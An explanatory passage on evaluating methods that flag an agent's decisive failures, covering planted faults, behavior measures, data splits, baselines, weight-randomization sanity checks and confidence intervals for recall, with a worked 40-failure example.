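A planted fault is a defect that a tester deliberately puts into an agent or a run. Planted faults give the tester failures to study when an agent rarely fails, and the tester knows their origin. *Aegis* (2025) starts with successful, reliably repeatable runs of several language-model agents. It then alters what an agent receives before it acts or replaces its correct action with a faulty one. *AgenTracer* (2025) combines planted errors with corrections of real failures. Using both is sensible because a flag may recognize planted errors by their style.

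For classical agents, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark with faults that an engineer can't find just by reading the code. One agent that collects treasure has a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, so it settles for small treasures nearby. An agent that cools a data center gets temperature readings that are 5°C too high. Another learned in summer weather and has to work in winter. A language model then tries to repair each agent with the help of an explanation method, and the score is

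$$\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where $P_{\text{post}}$ is the performance of the repaired agent, $P_{\text{broken}}$ that of the faulty one and $P_{\text{clean}}$ that of an agent without the fault. If these are 70, 40 and 100, the repair has recovered half of the loss.

The design includes two controls that would also suit a test of flags. If a repairer who gets no explanation does as well as one who gets flags, the flags were unnecessary. If even a repairer who gets a description of the fault fails, the difficulty lies in making the repair, not in finding the fault. Rachum and colleagues expect that some explanations will make repairs worse by pointing to a real symptom that didn't cause the failure, but they have not published results yet.

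Even when the fault is known, the states where it does harm still have to be identified. A sensor that reads 5°C too high affects every state, but it matters only where the wrong reading leads to a worse action. To find these states, one can run the faulty agent and the clean one from the same starting states and keep those where the faulty agent's action succeeds much less often. Both actions have to be followed by the same later behavior, or the comparison will also count mistakes made after this decision.

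Planted faults may also differ from those that occur in practice. Rachum and colleagues mention data pipeline errors and mismatches between the software versions used in training and deployment, neither of which their list covers. A flag that catches every planted fault may do much worse on these.

### Making an unwanted behavior measurable

Some failures are habits rather than events. A car that always drives too close to the one ahead may complete a thousand trips without a crash, and a list of crashes would not mention it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behavior as any function that assigns a number to a policy, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows more of the behavior. Their measure for tailgating is

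$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\big[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}$ is a fixed set of observations with another car close ahead. For each one, the measure takes the probability that the agent doesn't slow down, and then averages them. It requires no new runs, so it adds no randomness from traffic.

The same idea can turn "follows the paint" into a known failure of the delivery robot. Take pairs of observations that show a junction with stairs on the right, once with the marking leading right ($o_R$) and once with it leading left ($o_L$). The measure is

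$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(\text{right} \mid o_R) - \pi(\text{right} \mid o_L)\big]$$

The difference is 1 for a robot that always follows the marking and 0 for one that ignores it. The junctions where the difference is large form a list of states the flag should catch, including B, where the robot has never failed.

A driving example in BXRL shows why this is useful alongside reward-based scores. The agent first learned to avoid collisions by driving slowly and staying in the right lane. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed made up for the penalties. A flag based on expected reward might not treat these crashes as mistakes. Rachum and colleagues picked six observations in which turning left, turning right or speeding up had led to a crash two steps later, and measured how likely the agent was to repeat those actions.

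Six hand-picked observations can demonstrate the idea but not represent all collisions, and Rachum and colleagues discuss how hard it is to choose observations. For example, a measure of overtaking that uses a car 20 meters ahead would give a low score to an agent that overtakes at 10 meters. An agent may also act strangely in observations that it would never reach. They did not implement any method for explaining the behaviors, so BXRL provides a way to specify what a test should look for, but no evidence that any flag would find it. The tester should not show the observations in the measure to whoever tunes the flag.

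### Splitting the failures and fixing the cut-offs

Neighboring states in a run are often almost identical. If a tester assigns states at random to a tuning set and a test set, both will contain moments from the same crash, and the flag can succeed by recognizing that crash. Assigning whole runs is better, but the same type of failure, such as repainted junctions, can still appear in both sets. The tester should therefore split the data by type of failure and hold out each type in turn, which shows which failures the flag can catch without being tuned on similar ones.

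The tester must fix the combination rule and all cut-offs before the test. Suppose 20 versions of a flag each have a true recall of 60%, and a tester tries them all on 40 failures. If their errors are independent, the best version will appear to have a recall of about 74% by luck. Real versions resemble one another, so the effect will usually be smaller, but it still grows as the tester tries more versions.

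The flag then needs to be compared with simpler ones under the same alarm budget:

- states chosen at random
- the states that the agent visits least often
- the states with the lowest estimated value
- the states with the highest predicted risk from a monitor trained on earlier failures, such as SMARLA

Simple baselines can be hard to beat. In the robot example, flagging the states with the lowest values was enough to catch D. Flagging the rarest states might also work, because the repainted junction is new. If the combined flag does no better than these baselines, the extra rollouts and causal checks were not worth running. Leaving out one signal at a time shows which signals contributed.

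The comparison should record which failures each flag caught as well as how many. Suppose the combined flag catches 24 of 40 failures and a baseline catches 18, with 15 in common. The combined flag then catches nine that the baseline misses, and misses three that the baseline catches. If the flags were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so a lead of six failures would not establish that the combined flag is better.

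### Randomizing the network

A flag can look convincing without depending on what the agent learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found this problem in explanations of image classifiers. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the saliency maps. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't depend on the network. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels to see whether the maps depended on the relationship between images and labels in the training data.

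*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the test with random weights to agents in four games, using 1,000 states from each. Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for such agents, depended relatively little on the weights of the output layer, which turn the network's internal signals into action values. Huber and colleagues stress that the test identifies methods that don't work but can't show how well the others work.

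Even a failed sanity check needs careful interpretation, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the images. Both guided and ordinary backpropagation passed in specially built tasks with several objects. If an image contains only one object, a map of what matters may look like a map of what is visible for any network.

One applies the test to a flag by keeping the recorded states, randomizing the agent's weights and recomputing the flags. Two unrelated sets of 2,000 flags among 200,000 states would share about 20 states. If 1,500 of the flags stay in place, they mostly reflect the environment. A second check is to count the known failures that the randomized version catches. If it catches 28 of 40 and the original catches 30, the agent's training contributed little to the result.

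Some overlap in stakes is legitimate because turning toward the stairs is dangerous for almost any robot. Accurately measured stakes should stay high at the junctions even after randomization, but the risk, the causal check and the agent's own Q-gap should change much more. So the tester should randomize the weights for one signal at a time and write down the expected result before looking at the actual one.

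### A worked test with 40 failures

In a made-up example, a test covers 200,000 states, 40 of which are decisive steps. A flag for high stakes marks 2,000 states, and the causal check reduces these to 400.

| | High stakes | High stakes and misleading cause |
|---|---|---|
| States flagged | 2,000 | 400 |
| Decisive steps caught | 30 | 24 |
| Recall | 75% | 60% |
| Precision | 1.5% | 6% |
| Compared with random flags | 75 times | 300 times |
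| 95% interval for recall | 60% to 86% | 45% to 74% |

The precision is low because only one state in 5,000 is a decisive step. The first flag correctly leaves 99% of the other states unmarked, but marking 1% of almost 200,000 states produces 1,970 false alarms. Any flag that marks 2,000 states can have a precision of at most 2%, because there are only 40 decisive steps to find. At three minutes per marked state, the first list takes 100 hours to review and the second takes 20.

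The advantage over chance rose from 75 to 300 mainly because the second flag marks fewer states. Keeping only the highest scores can improve this ratio for any flag. The proper comparison is with the 400 states that have the highest stakes. If those also include 24 decisive steps, the causal check did not improve the ranking, although it might still help to explain the flags.

The check also removed six real failures along with 1,594 other states. The removed states were still about 19 times as likely to be decisive as a random state. Some of the six failures may have had another cause, such as a faulty motor, so high stakes and high risk should be enough to flag a state even without a misleading cause.

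The intervals in the table use the Wilson formula, which works better than the usual approximation when there are few cases:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed recall, $n$ is the number of known failures, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a flag catches three quarters of 40 known failures, its true recall may be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take almost 290 failures. The 200,000 states don't narrow it, because only the decisive steps count toward recall.

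The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes independent failures. If the 40 failures belong to eight types and the flag always catches either all or none of a type, there are only eight independent cases. Catching six of the eight types gives the same recall of 75%, but with an interval from 41% to 93%.

### Failures nobody has found and mistakes nobody has made

Known failures may not resemble unknown ones. Recorded failures are often those that are easy to notice, and planted failures are limited to what the tester thought of. A recall of 75% on known failures therefore does not mean the flag will catch 75% of future failures. Holding out whole types of failure gives some evidence about unfamiliar failures, but only about types that someone already knows.

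Testers can also check unflagged states at random, which doesn't require a list of known failures. Suppose a tester picks 3,000 of the 198,000 unflagged states, tries the other actions in each and finds no mistake. With 95% confidence, the rate of mistakes is then below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. That still allows almost 200 mistakes among the unflagged states, five times the number of known failures. Lowering that limit to ten mistakes would require checking about 59,000 states without finding one. Random checks can reveal that a flag misses a common kind of mistake, but ruling out rare ones would take an impractical number of checks.

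Another objection is that many of the 1,970 false alarms may be states like the junction by the stairs, which are worth testing even though the robot acts well there. Counting them as errors would favor a flag that reacts only to past mistakes.

A test of the flag should report two kinds of precision. The first is the share of flags that fall on decisive steps, which is 1.5% here. The second is the share that fall on states where a different action would have led to failure, which the tester can measure by replaying a random sample. If 150 of 200 sampled flags qualify, the second figure is 75%. This figure has to come from rollouts, because using the score that raised the flags would be circular. The sample also needs to include successful runs. A flag raised equally often in the same kinds of states, whether the run succeeds or fails, may be good for finding places to test but useless as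 a warning.

Despite the second figure, reviewers still spend time on each extra flag, and a supervisor who reacts to one during a run can spoil a delivery that was going well. Canale and Soulis therefore mix 25 successful runs with their 62 failures when they test live supervision. They also penalize each intervention by five percentage points, in addition to any harm it does. A flag on the junction by the stairs can be worth a reviewer's time before deployment but cause an unnecessary interruption afterwards.
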